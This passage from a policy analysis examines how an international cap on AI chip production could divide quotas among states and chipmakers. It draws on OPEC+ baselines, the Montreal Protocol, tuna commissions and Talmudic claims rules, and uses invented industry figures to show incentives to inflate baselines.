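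The agreement would also need to specify when a chip counts against a quota. Epoch AI estimates that a fab makes the logic chip about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, and that packaging takes place about eight weeks before shipment. If the agreement counted chips only when they shipped, a designer could stockpile unpackaged logic chips at the end of one year and finish them in the next, or keep them in case the agreement collapsed.

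### States

If states held the quotas, the international body would first divide the cap among governments, and each government would then divide its share among companies. Treaties usually bind states, so this arrangement fits most easily with existing law. Japan's trade ministry carried out the second step when it divided the country's car-export limit among carmakers.

Suppose a government receives quota for 1 million chips and has two producers, which made 900,000 and 300,000 chips the year before (invented numbers). If it divides the quota in proportion to past output, the first gets 750,000 and the second 250,000. If it holds an auction, the amounts depend on their bids. If it issues licences at its own discretion, it could give the smaller firm 400,000 on condition that the firm builds a second fab or supplies public hospitals. Governments would probably like being free to choose the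 method, but a company with fabs in several countries would face a different rule in each. The company's share would also depend on whether a foreign-owned fab draws on the quota of its host country or its owner's home country.

State quotas make enforcement less direct, because the international body would have to press a government to act against its most valuable company. The government could ignore a small excess and then dispute the count. Inspectors would therefore still need figures for each fab, and the agreement would need a penalty for countries whose companies overproduce. A reasonable penalty would be to deduct somewhat more than the excess from the country's quota for the following year.

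### Who collects the quota rent

A cap that holds output below what producers would otherwise make raises the price. Quota rent is the extra profit that the quota holder earns as a result:

quota rent = Q × (P − C)

Here Q is the number of chips the cap allows, P is their price under the cap, and C is the cost of making the last permitted chip, including an ordinary return on investment.

In this invented example, producers would make 10 million chips without a cap, at a cost of $20,000 each. A cap of 8 million raises the price to $26,000.

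| | Chips sold | Price | Buyers pay | Companies' quota rent | Government receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10 million | $20,000 | $200 billion | none | none |
| Cap, free quotas | 8 million | $26,000 | $208 billion | $48 billion | none |
| Cap, auctioned quotas | 8 million | $26,000 | $208 billion | none | $48 billion |

Buyers pay the same price in both capped cases, because they compete for the same 8 million chips. A company that received its quota free would have no reason to charge less. In an auction with enough bidders, companies would bid close to $6,000 a chip, and the rent would go to whoever ran the auction. The Japanese ministry gave its car quotas away, so the rent went to the car makers and their dealers. At Feenstra's estimate of $434 a car, the rent on 1.68 million cars was about $730 million in the first year.

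The company that holds a chip quota might not keep all the rent. If Nvidia held the quota and only TSMC could make its chips, TSMC could raise its wafer prices and take part of the $6,000. If TSMC held the quota, Nvidia could bargain for some of the rent only if TSMC needed Nvidia's orders.

Some scarcity profit exists even without a cap. TSMC is considering raising wafer prices for 2027 by 5 to 10 percent, and customers who want more than their original allocation may have to pay premiums that bring the increase to as much as 25 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. TSMC has not confirmed the increase for CoWoS, its advanced packaging. Nvidia, which pays these prices, had a gross margin of 74.8 percent in its latest quarter. A cap set at the fabs' present capacity would add to scarcity profit only once new fabs could produce chips that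 the cap did not allow.

Auctioning quotas instead of giving them away would give the public the value of a scarcity that governments created, and would let a newcomer with no past output buy a share. But an auction only works if several companies bid. In Taiwan, TSMC would be the only serious bidder among the foundries and could win by offering almost nothing. South Korea would have the same problem with Samsung. Letting Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon bid would solve this, but it would turn a foundry quota into a designer quota. A worldwide auction would attract more bidders and could also pay for the inspectors, whom the MIRI draft would fund through contributions from the members of the Executive Council. But a country whose companies were outbid could be left with no production, and few governments would sign an agreement that allowed this.

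Article 58 also allowed a levy on each tonne a firm produced above a reference level, with the money going to firms that had fallen below theirs. A levy collects some of the rent without an auction, but it does not guarantee a ceiling on output, because a producer that expects a high enough price will pay the levy and keep producing. It is therefore a poor fit for an agreement meant to limit the number of chips.

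Quota rent is also the gain from cheating. Article 58 limited fines for exceeding a quota to the value of the excess output. In the invented example, an illegal chip earns its maker $6,000 and could bring a fine of $26,000, so the fine deters cheating only if the chance of detection is above 23 percent. The temptation is greater for a company with idle production lines. If it has already paid for its machines and can make another chip for $12,000, it gains $14,000, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 54 percent. An agreement on chips would need much larger fines, cuts to future quotas, or inspectors who rarely miss a violation.

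### Taiwan as a quota holder

Taiwan produces the most AI chips but would have trouble holding a state quota, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. China claims Taiwan as its territory and, under the MIRI draft, could veto any arrangement it disliked.

Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan make declarations about AI and open its facilities to inspection, as it has done for nuclear safeguards. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

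This would probably be enough to get inspectors into TSMC's fabs, but it does not settle who holds the quota. Safeguards impose duties, and Taiwan can accept them without anyone deciding its legal status. A quota is also an entitlement, so someone must be able to claim it, divide it and object if it shrinks. If Taiwan were not listed separately, China might argue that TSMC's output belonged in the Chinese total.

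The commissions that manage tuna fishing give Taiwan its own catch limits. They list it separately from China as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in many international bodies. The convention behind the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission uses the category of "fishing entity", taken from the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement, which lets Taiwan accept obligations and take part in decisions without anyone calling it a state. In 2018 that commission limited Chinese Taipei to 10,481 tonnes of bigeye tuna caught on longlines, and China to 8,224. China also belongs to the Atlantic tuna commission, which punished Taiwan by cutting its bigeye limit for 2006 to 4,600 tonnes, less than a third of the earlier amount, after complaints that Taiwanese vessels had disguised where they caught their fish.

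The tuna model is the better one for a quota because it gives Taiwan a figure and a place in the discussions, but it may be hard to apply to chips. Tuna matters little to China's security, and the longline limits for China and Taiwan were similar, whereas Taiwan's quota for advanced AI chips would be several times China's if it followed present output. Beijing might accept the name "Chinese Taipei" but still dispute the size of the quota. Giving the quota directly to TSMC would avoid the question of what to call Taiwan, but Taiwan's government would still have to admit the inspectors and enforce the limit in its own courts. The most workable text might list Chinese Taipei as a "chip-producing entity" with its own quota and let Taiwan assign that quota to TSMC under its own law.

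## Quotas based on current market share, and the race to raise the baseline

The simplest way to divide a cap is to let every producer keep its present share of the market:

quota = cap × (own baseline output / total baseline output)

The baseline is the past output used to set the quota, usually from a single year. The European Commission's steel quotas worked roughly this way.

Quotas based on current market share have several advantages. Officials can use fab logs, invoices and customs records to establish what a producer made last year, so they don't have to judge whether a company's plans are realistic, or whether one country deserves a chip industry more than another. They also cause little disruption. If the cap equalled last year's output, every fab could keep running at the same rate and every customer could keep its supplier. If the cap were lower, all producers would cut by the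 same percentage, which governments could at least explain at home.

But the rule rewards whoever expanded first, which is awkward for an agreement meant to slow AI down. A company that held back, whether out of caution or because its fab took longer to build, would get a smaller quota than one that rushed, for as long as the shares stayed fixed.

The next table shows a sample industry with real company names but invented outputs. One unit is a fixed number of AI chips of equal performance. SMIC is China's largest foundry. The cap is 1,000 units, the same as last year's total output.

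| Producer and site | Output last year | Planned output in three years | Quota by market share | Quota as share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 67% |
| TSMC, Arizona | 60 | 240 | 60 | 25% |
| Samsung, South Korea | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Samsung, Texas | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Intel | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| SMIC | 80 | 240 | 80 | 33% |
| Rapidus | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0% |
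| Total | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

TSMC gets 860 units across its two sites and Rapidus gets nothing. A higher cap would not help Rapidus, because its share of any total is zero. If the cap were 2,000, TSMC would receive 1,720 units, which is 280 more than it plans to make, and Rapidus still could not use its fab for AI chips. Negotiators would need a separate rule for fabs under construction when the cap begins, and would have to decide whether plans count toward a quota.

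### What a producer gains by expanding in the base year

Suppose the producers learn that next year will be the base year, and SMIC doubles its output to 160 units while the others keep theirs unchanged. Total baseline output is now 1,080, so SMIC's quota is 1,000 × 160/1,080, or about 148 units instead of 80. It keeps the extra 68 units in every later year. Those units come out of its competitors' quotas, with TSMC's falling from 860 to 796, Samsung's from 50 to 46 and Intel's from 10 to 9.

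SMIC could make the extra chips at a loss and still profit from the larger quota. Suppose one unit is 8,000 chips, which makes the cap 8 million chips, and each permitted chip earns the $6,000 of quota rent from the earlier invented example. The additional 68 units are then worth about $3.3 billion a year. To get them, SMIC had to make 640,000 more chips in the base year. Even if it lost $10,000 on each, or $6.4 billion in total, the rent would cover the loss in about two years.

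TSMC would gain much less from the same effort. If it alone added 80 units in the base year, its quota would rise by only 10, from 860 to 870, because it already holds most of the market and a larger total baseline would mostly dilute its own share. When the cap equals current output, the first extra unit of baseline raises a producer's quota by about one unit minus its market share, or 0.92 units for SMIC and 0.14 for TSMC. The pressure to race would therefore fall mainly on small producers and the governments behind them. This is mildly reassuring, since a small producer can rarely double its output in a year, but Samsung and Intel have advanced lines that make few AI chips and could switch some of them to AI chip production.

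If all the producers doubled their output, their quotas would all stay the same. But the world would have an extra 1,000 units of AI chips, and the fabs could make twice what the cap allowed. A badly chosen base year could therefore cause the build-up that the cap was meant to prevent.

It would also be hard to prove that a company was expanding to enlarge its future quota. Chipmakers are expanding as fast as they can in 2026 because customers will buy whatever they make, so a company expanding for quota would look the same from outside.

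### Baselines of output, capacity and equipment

Negotiators could base quotas on installed capacity, meaning what a fab could make if it ran fully, or on the equipment a producer owns, rather than on output. The choice changes each producer's share even if nobody cheats. In the next table, which is also invented, capacity means the number of AI chips each producer could make if it used all its suitable production lines for them.

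| Producer | Output | Quota from output | Capacity | Quota from capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 860 | 860 | 1,500 | 750 |
| Samsung | 50 | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| Intel | 10 | 10 | 150 | 75 |
| SMIC | 80 | 80 | 120 | 60 |
| Rapidus | 0 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Intel's quota is more than seven times as large under the capacity baseline, because it has suitable production lines that make other products. SMIC's quota is smaller under that baseline, because in this example it already uses most of its suitable capacity for AI chips.

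An output baseline is the most expensive kind to inflate, because the producer has to make real chips. The cheapest method would be to switch existing lines from phone processors to AI chips for a year, which would require new masks and sacrifice some phone sales but wouldn't require a new fab. A producer could also sell at a loss, stockpile chips that nobody has ordered, or bring forward the next year's production. If the baseline counted wafers or untested chips, a producer could run a line with a very low yield and still get credit for its defective output.

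Capacity is easier to exaggerate because estimating it requires judgement. Estimates depend on how many hours a machine runs between repairs, how many layers the chip needs, and whether production lines for phone chips count as potential AI chip lines. A company could choose the most favourable assumption for each. It could also install just enough machines to claim a working line, without the additional machines needed to make that line profitable.

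Equipment is easy to count, and inspectors could check purchases against the toolmakers' sales. But a producer can raise its count by buying machines and leaving them in crates, or by keeping obsolete ones it would otherwise scrap. The shares would also depend heavily on which machines counted. ASML has never been allowed to sell an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, so a baseline that counted only those machines would give SMIC no share, even though SMIC makes AI chips with older lithography.

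Capacity and equipment baselines have a further drawback if the authority updates them. Under a cap, a law-abiding producer can't gain a larger share by producing more, but it can build capacity that it isn't allowed to use and then cite that capacity to request a larger quota at the next review. Oil producers have argued over such claims for decades.

### Oil reserves, oil capacity and OPEC's quotas

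The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) began assigning formal production quotas in 1982. Over the next few years, several members announced that they had far more oil than they had previously reported. Oil & Gas Journal's *Comment* lists increases totaling 237 billion barrels: 26 billion in Kuwait in 1984, 64 billion in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and 34 billion in Iran in 1986, 28 billion in Iraq in 1987, and 85 billion in Saudi Arabia in 1988.

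Many writers attribute the increases to the quotas, which at the time depended partly on reserves. The Christian Science Monitor's *Does OPEC really have 80 percent of the world's oil* describes members "jockeying" for quota and says some reserve figures rose by 40 to 200 percent in a single year. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991* calls quota-seeking the main motive and notes that the increases came without major discoveries and while oil prices were falling. The comment in Oil & Gas Journal treats quota-seeking as one explanation among several.

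Some of the oil that OPEC members added to their reserve estimates probably did exist. In a later round of increases, Iraq raised its estimate from 115 to 143 billion barrels, and within days Iran raised its own from 138 to 150 billion. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's reserves reflect politics* accepts that the timing was political, but argues that these countries already had very large reserves for their rate of production before the revisions. Iraq had no quota at the time, though other members were likely to want it to accept one as its output grew.

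The reserve claims of the 1980s also may not have won much quota. After the price crash of 1986, Saudi Arabia insisted on a guaranteed share of about 25 percent, according to the research group MERIP. It could insist because it had enough spare capacity to flood the market and enough savings to withstand the low prices. Saudi Arabia raised its reserve figure only in 1988, according to Oil & Gas Journal, after it had secured that share. The quotas probably encouraged members to overstate their reserves, since no outsider could check the fields, but bargaining power seems to have mattered more than any formula.

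OPEC+, which joins OPEC members with Russia and other allies, has recently tried to replace such claims with outside assessments of capacity. Argus Media reported that the group postponed new baselines from 2025 to 2026 and then to 2027 while its members disagreed about the process, which included assessments by the consultancies Rystad, Wood Mackenzie and IHS. Members that had expanded, such as the UAE and Iraq, wanted larger quotas. African members, whose fields were declining, did not want smaller ones, according to Lawler, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025), in *OPEC+ Adopts Plan for 2027 Baselines Ahead of July Output Hike Talks*. Angola left at the start of 2024 after receiving a lower target than it had asked for.

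The mechanism that ministers approved on 30 November 2025 defines capacity as the highest average daily output that a country can reach within 90 days and sustain for a full year, including planned maintenance (Argus Media, *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines*, 2025). The consultants were also to consider planned drilling and new projects, and members could seek a new assessment every year. OPEC+ would then set each member's quota at the same percentage of its capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited by EnterpriseAM. This is the market-share formula applied to capacity instead of output.

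OPEC+ wanted its members to expand. PE Media Network's *OPEC set to strengthen its hand* describes the mechanism as a way to win back market share from producers such as the United States, Guyana and Brazil, and the Saudi energy minister said it rewarded those who invest. A chip agreement modelled on it would reward companies for building fabs, which is the opposite of what the agreement is meant to do.

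EnergyNow (2025) reported that the American firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton would assess 19 of the 22 OPEC+ members. Russia, Venezuela and Iran, all under American sanctions, objected to using a firm from the United States. OPEC+ found another assessor for Russia and Venezuela. For Iran, Argus Media reported in November 2025 that the baseline would be its average output in August, September and October 2026, so Iran knew eight months ahead which three months would count. Because of the war in the Gulf, it is impossible to tell whether Iran used that notice to raise its output. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat later reported that Iran had relied on its own data (*«أوبك بلس» يعتمد نتائج مراجعة القدرات الإنتاجية مرجعاً لخطوط الأساس في 2027*, 2026).

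The UAE left OPEC on 1 May 2026, before the assessments were finished. It had raised its capacity by nearly 40 percent in six years, to 4.85 million barrels a day, but its quota was 3.4 million, according to The National's *No more quotas* (2026). A member that had paid for so much capacity it could not use had an obvious reason to go. There was also a political cause. In Drilling Contractor's *UAE announces withdrawal from OPEC*, the chairman of Wood Mackenzie describes the quota dispute as part of a deeper conflict with Saudi Arabia. By late November the UAE was pumping at record levels, according to NDTV Profit's *OPEC+ Delays Decisions On Output, Capacity At Key Meeting*.

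Iraq then disputed its assessment. The consultants put its capacity at 4.92 million barrels a day, close to the International Energy Agency's estimate of 4.87 million. Iraq's oil minister wrote to OPEC that the country could reach 5.2 million, according to Fakti.bg's *Iraq disputes OPEC+ assessment of its oil capacity*. The two sides also disagreed about Iraq's recent output. Baghdad claimed nearly 4.9 million barrels a day for October, while the outside sources that OPEC uses gave 4.49 million.

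If each member could produce 80 percent of its capacity (a hypothetical figure), a capacity rating of 5.2 million barrels a day instead of 4.92 million would let Iraq produce 224,000 more barrels a day. At the late-November price of about $95 a barrel, that is nearly $8 billion a year before costs, enough to explain the argument. The day after the meeting, Iraq's deputy prime minister for energy said the country was seeking a quota of 5.9 million, according to Khaleej Times' *Iraq in talks with Opec to raise oil quota to 5.9 million* (2026). That quota exceeds the capacity in the minister's letter, so at least one of the two figures was probably an opening bid.

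The OPEC+ ministers met on 29 November 2026 and endorsed the assessments as a reference for the 2027 baselines, but set no new quotas. Some countries asked for more talks with the consultants, which are due to finish by the end of March, and the ministers put off the output decision until 6 June 2027 or earlier (Hürriyet Daily News, *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns*). Delegates said the old targets would stay in place for the first quarter (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026, *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*). Kazakhstan also thought its assessment was too low. OPEC+ has not published the national results (Libnanews, *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas*), so outsiders can't judge who is right.

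Reuters reported that Iraq was considering suspending its membership or leaving. Iraq's oil ministry then denied any such plan and called its objection "purely technical", according to Arab News' *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership*. For now OPEC+ has 21 members, one fewer than when it ordered the assessments.

Most of these quotas did not limit production at the time. Trend's *Global oil market faces potential 3.8-mb/d surplus in early 2027* reported that the consultancy Rystad expected the 17 countries with quotas to produce 32.3 million barrels a day in early 2027, against combined targets of 34.45 million. Iraq was fighting over its share of a future limit. Chip producers would have a stronger reason to fight, because a cap below current output would limit production from the first day.

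### The base years of the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, initially used a base year that had already ended. When governments adopted it in September 1987, they set limits for CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, using each country's production and consumption in 1986. Industrial countries had to freeze both at that level from the middle of 1989. Companies could not gain a larger allowance by increasing output after the signing, apart from a narrow exception for plants already under construction.

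For HCFCs, which replaced CFCs in many uses, governments set developing countries' baseline in a future year. A 1995 decision required those countries to freeze their consumption in 2016 at the 2015 level. In September 2007 governments tightened the schedule and replaced the 2015 baseline with the average of 2009 and 2010, for both production and consumption. Countries still had more than a year to expand before the new baseline period began.

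HCFC output grew quickly in developing countries before the baseline years, above all in China, but the evidence is too mixed to say how much of the growth came from producers trying to raise their quotas. Demand for air-conditioners was also booming, and some factories had another reason to make more HCFC-22, the most common HCFC, because they earned carbon credits for destroying a waste gas from its production.

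HFCs, the next generation of refrigerants, are a clearer case. Under a 2016 amendment, China's baseline depended mainly on its HFC output from 2020 to 2022, and Chinese companies expected their own quotas to follow their output in those years. They added capacity and kept producing at very low prices, sometimes at a loss. The industry called this a fight for quota. It is close to what SMIC does in the sample industry.

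As a precaution, the fund that helps developing countries convert their factories refused to pay for converting production lines away from HCFCs if they were installed after 21 September 2007, the date of the new schedule. Expanding after that date could still raise a country's baseline.

### Ways to make a baseline harder to inflate

A past base year is the strongest protection against a race to raise the baseline, as long as it ended before producers had reason to expect a cap. The base year fixes only the shares, so negotiators could still set the cap at today's output or any other level. But old shares may be badly out of date, especially among chip designers. If each site received its own quota, a base year of 2024 would also give almost nothing to TSMC's first Arizona fab, which began production late that year.

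Governments must also convince producers that they won't switch to a more recent base year. If a producer expects the next round of talks to use newer figures, it will race to increase its market share before those figures are set. Long negotiations make a change more likely, because the agreed year looks more unfair each year.

Averaging several years weakens the incentive without removing it. Suppose the baseline is a three-year average and SMIC makes 80, 80 and 160 units while everyone else stays level. SMIC's average is about 107 and its quota about 104, so it gains 24 units instead of the 68 it would gain if only the latest year counted. But averaging also penalises producers whose growth isn't an attempt to raise their quota. If SMIC had made 20, 40 and 80 units while the rest of the industry made 480, 660 and 920, its share would be 8 percent in the latest year but 6.4 percent over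 all three, so its quota would be 64 units instead of 80.

An outside audit would catch invented figures, unsold chips and wafers that never became working products. It would not prevent real expansion, since an auditor could confirm all 160 of SMIC's units. The oil assessments also suggest that the United States and China would fight over who did the auditing. A joint team with access to the same fab logs, test results and sales records would probably work better than a firm from either country. Auditing past output should be easier than auditing capacity, because the team would not have to guess how much a fab could produce.

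Governments could also agree to a standstill, under which nobody installs new chipmaking equipment during the talks. They could check this fairly well for ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, and less well for the many other machines in a fab. A standstill would stop producers from inflating a baseline set by capacity or equipment, but they could still raise their output of AI chips by moving wafers over from phone chips.

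A standstill would hurt latecomers most. Rapidus could be left with an unfinished fab throughout the talks while TSMC kept selling everything it could make. That would give TSMC's supporters little reason to hurry and Japan a strong reason to threaten to walk out. Limiting the standstill to perhaps six months would reduce this problem, and basing quotas on output from before the talks would make a standstill much less necessary.

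## National production targets as claims on a limited total

A country whose fabs make few AI chips would gain little if shares of the cap were based on past output, so its government would probably want its plans to count instead. Most governments that have a chip industry, or hope to build one, have already published targets, usually for 2030. They set these targets without a cap in mind, but under a cap each one would become a claim on the same limited total.

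### What the targets measure

The United States has two targets. In early 2024 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, expected federal investments to put the country on track to make "roughly 20%" of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030, up from zero, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. GAO, Congress's audit office, repeated the department's estimate in December 2025. The Trump administration wants American fabs to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026).

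The 40 percent target is a share of American demand, so its size depends on how much Americans buy. If they bought, hypothetically, 70 percent of the world's AI chips, the target would equal 28 percent of world output. Taiwan called a 40 percent shift "impossible", but the Reuters headline that the Stimson Center cites is about moving 40 percent of chip capacity to the United States, which is different from meeting 40 percent of American demand.

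The EU's target for 2030 is at least 20 percent of world production, by value, of what the Council of the European Union calls "cutting-edge and sustainable semiconductors". The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) shows that the target and its starting point use different measures. "Cutting-edge" means below 5 nanometres, and in 2020 no fab in the EU could make chips below 22 nanometres. The European Commission nevertheless put the EU's starting share at 10 percent, because it counted revenue across the whole value chain from companies headquartered in the EU. A similar measure in the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) includes equipment makers, so ASML's sales of lithography machines raise Europe's share of "production".

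In 2024 the European Commission forecast that, even on the generous measure, the EU would reach only 11.7 percent by 2030. The auditors judged that the EU was very unlikely to meet the target, because it would have to roughly quadruple its production capacity. The Commission's June 2026 proposal keeps the target and includes a plant that would combine leading-edge chipmaking with advanced packaging, but pilot production there might start only between 2030 and 2033. In October 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) still put the EU's share of world production below 10 percent.

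The Asian targets use other measures. Japan's economy ministry wants companies that make chips in Japan to have combined chip sales of more than 15 trillion yen in 2030. It is also paying for Rapidus to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips from 2027. South Korea's industry ministry set a goal in 2022 of 10 percent of the world market for chips other than memory. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and the CHIPS Act* (2023) also mentions a $450 billion commitment by Korean industry up to 2030, but that is a spending figure and does not determine how many chips are made. The same report describes China as seeking global dominance in chip design and production by 2030, without a numerical target. China's best-known numerical goal was to meet 70 percent of its own demand by 2025. India has mainly offered subsidies. The planned capacity of its first large commercial fab, at Dholera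 in Gujarat, is given in wafers, and the fab's nodes are too old for competitive AI chips.

| Government | Target | What it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | About 20% by 2030 | World output of leading-edge logic | One of TSMC's six planned Arizona fabs in operation by spring 2026 |
| United States, 2026 | 40% by January 2029 | American demand for advanced chips | Most supply still comes from Taiwan |
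| EU | 20% by 2030 | World output of cutting-edge chips, by value | Official forecast of 11.7%, on a broader measure |
| Japan | Over 15 trillion yen by 2030 | Chip sales of companies producing in Japan | Rapidus not yet in mass production |
| South Korea | 10% by 2030 | World market for non-memory chips | About 3% when the ministry set the goal |
| China | 70% by 2025 | China's own chip demand | Missed, by most estimates |
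| India | 50,000 wafers a month at Dholera | Wafers at 28 nm and older nodes | Plant not yet at planned output |

The targets in this column are in different units, so they cannot be added directly, and converting them to a common unit gives unstable results. At an assumed 150 yen to the dollar, Japan's 15 trillion yen is $100 billion. That is about 13 percent of world chip revenue in 2025, which the European Parliamentary Research Service gives as $796 billion, but less than 7 percent of the $1.51 trillion projected for 2026. Japan's share would fall by about half in a year with no change in its plans, because chip revenue elsewhere is rising so quickly. Europe's share also depends on the unit. An industry forecast reproduced by the European Court of Auditors gives Europe 8 percent of the world's wafer capacity in 2030, compared with the EU's 11.7 percent by revenue.

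The American and European goals, each 20 percent, are the closest to being comparable, since both concern shares of the world's most advanced chips. Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the advanced logic chips used for AI, according to the Stimson Center. If Taiwan claimed its present share, the three claims would total 130 percent, not counting any by South Korea, Japan or China. The total is rough because the American goal covers logic chips, the European one is measured by value, and Taiwan has not announced 90 percent as a target.

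In a growing industry, governments might meet all three targets. If world output tripled, Taiwan's share could fall from 90 to 60 percent and it would still make twice as many chips as before. If a cap held output level, Taiwan would have to cut its production by a third to reach the same share. Under a cap, governments can therefore meet their targets only at one another's expense.

### Four ways to divide too little

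Economists call this a claims problem. An authority has an amount E to divide, several parties have claims on it, and the claims add up to more than E. A rule must give out exactly E, with no party receiving less than zero or more than it claimed. Barry O'Neill (1982) formalized the problem in *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud*, starting from old rabbinic cases about heirs who had been promised more than the estate contained. William Thomson's surveys (2003 and 2015) compare many rules by their properties.

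Four of those rules are enough to show how much chip producers could gain or lose. In the formulas, c is a producer's claim, and λ is a number the authority adjusts until the awards add up to the cap.

| Rule | Award to each producer | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | λ × c | Everyone gets the same percentage of their claim |
| Equal awards | the smaller of c and λ | Everyone gets the same amount, but never more than they claimed |
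| Equal losses | the larger of c − λ and 0 | Everyone gives up the same amount, but never ends up below zero |
| Talmud | if the cap is at most half of all claims: the smaller of c/2 and λ; otherwise: c minus the smaller of c/2 and λ | Equal awards up to half of each claim, then equal losses |

The Talmud rule in the table is based on two passages in the Mishnah, the oldest part of the Talmud. In one, two people hold a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The second person has conceded half the garment, so the first takes that half and they split the disputed half equally, which leaves them with three-quarters and one-quarter. The other passage divides an estate among three widows with claims of 100, 200 and 300. If the estate is 100, each gets a third of it. If it is 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, and if it is 300, they get 50, 100 and 150. For centuries commentators struggled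 to find one principle behind all three divisions. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler found one in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* (1985). If any two of the widows pool what they received and divide it again by the garment method, each gets the same amount as before. The Talmud rule is the only one with this property for every estate and every set of claims.

The sample industry, whose outputs are invented, can serve as a test. Each producer claims its planned output. These claims total 2,000 units, and the cap is 1,000.

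| Producer | Output last year | Claim | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 860 | 1,440 | 720 | 440 | 1,000 | 720 |
| Samsung | 50 | 160 | 80 | 160 | 0 | 80 |
| Intel | 10 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| SMIC | 80 | 240 | 120 | 240 | 0 | 120 |
| Rapidus | 0 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 30 |

Under equal awards, the four smaller producers get everything they planned, and TSMC has to cut its present output by almost half. Under equal losses, each producer would have to give up 440 units, which is more than any of the smaller ones claimed, so they get nothing and TSMC can expand. SMIC, Samsung and Intel would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan would probably refuse equal awards and everyone else would refuse equal losses, so the serious choice is between the proportional rule and the Talmud rule.

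These two rules give the same result here only because the cap happens to be exactly half of the claims. They separate if the cap is 1,300:

| Producer | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 936 | 740 | 1,250 | 1,020 |
| Samsung | 104 | 160 | 0 | 80 |
| Intel | 65 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| SMIC | 156 | 240 | 50 | 120 |
| Rapidus | 39 | 60 | 0 | 30 |

Under the Talmud rule, all of the extra 300 units go to TSMC. The four smaller producers get exactly half of their claims at any cap between 400 and 1,600, and TSMC absorbs every change. A small producer might like this because it could plan a fab without worrying about the next round of talks over the cap. TSMC would have a strong reason to lobby for a looser cap, since it would gain the most from one.

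Supporters of the Talmud rule could say that people who get less than half of their claim are glad to get anything, while people who get more than half think about what is missing. Aumann and Maschler suggest a similar reason. This seems a weak basis for dividing an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the proportional rule is far easier to explain to a parliament.

Under the proportional rule, a claimant also can't gain by splitting into several claimants or merging with others, an advantage that O'Neill examined. Under equal awards, TSMC could divide itself into six subsidiaries with claims of 240 units each. Each would get 105, for a total of 630 instead of 440. Under equal losses, claimants can gain by merging. If the four smaller producers made a joint claim for 560 units, they would get 60 instead of nothing. Only the proportional rule prevents both kinds of gain, which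 matters for an agreement between countries because the EU could appear as one claimant or as twenty-seven, and TSMC could make a single claim for all its fabs or a separate one for each place where it has them.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether a claim can exceed the cap. TSMC claims 1,440 units, but the cap is 1,000. If the agreement cut that claim to 1,000 before dividing in proportion, TSMC would get 641 units instead of 720, and the other claimants would share the difference. The Talmud rule and equal awards give the same result with or without this limit.

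### Claims that cost nothing to make

All of these rules take the claims as given. In the original cases, a court could read the claims in a will or a marriage contract. A production target is only an announcement, so a government can enlarge its claim just by announcing a higher target. By contrast, SMIC had to make 640,000 extra chips to get a larger quota in the earlier example of a race to raise the baseline.

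How much a producer gains by exaggerating its plan depends on the rule. Suppose Japan doubles Rapidus's plan from 60 to 120 units and nobody else changes theirs. With a cap of 1,000, the proportional rule raises Rapidus's quota from 30 units to 58, and equal awards raises it from 60 to 120. Under equal losses, Rapidus would get nothing until it claimed more than 440 units. If everyone exaggerated by the same factor, the proportional quotas would not change. Under equal awards, a large enough factor would bring every claim to at least 200 units, and each producer would get 200, giving Rapidus, which has not mass-produced a chip, the same quota as TSMC.

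The EU's 20 percent target is only loosely connected to actual plans. EU governments must submit roadmaps for the bloc's digital targets, but the European Court of Auditors found that the roadmaps of the countries it visited gave no national contribution to the 20 percent, and that none of those countries had a strategy for building cutting-edge fabs. Chipmakers and officials regarded the figure as aspirational. A 2013 strategy also aimed to raise the EU's share. European capacity grew by 63 percent between 2012 and 2022, but the share fell because other regions grew faster. It may be just as hard to hold anyone to the new proposal, since its impact assessment lacks operational objectives, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026).

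### Evidence that a claim is serious

The American subsidy programme has had to separate real projects from speculative ones, and its methods could be adapted to quotas. According to GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), the Department of Commerce generally pays companies only after they prove they have reached a milestone, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or producing a minimum amount. Each milestone can have an expected date and a later due date, after which the company loses that payment. If the whole project is unfinished on a final "clawback" date, the department can demand back its earlier payments.

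By April 2026 companies other than Intel had completed 24 milestones, 20 of which had an expected date. The companies met every contractual due date but completed 11 of those 20 milestones later than expected, even though they had money at stake. This is a reason to distrust any claim that depends on a fab opening in a particular year.

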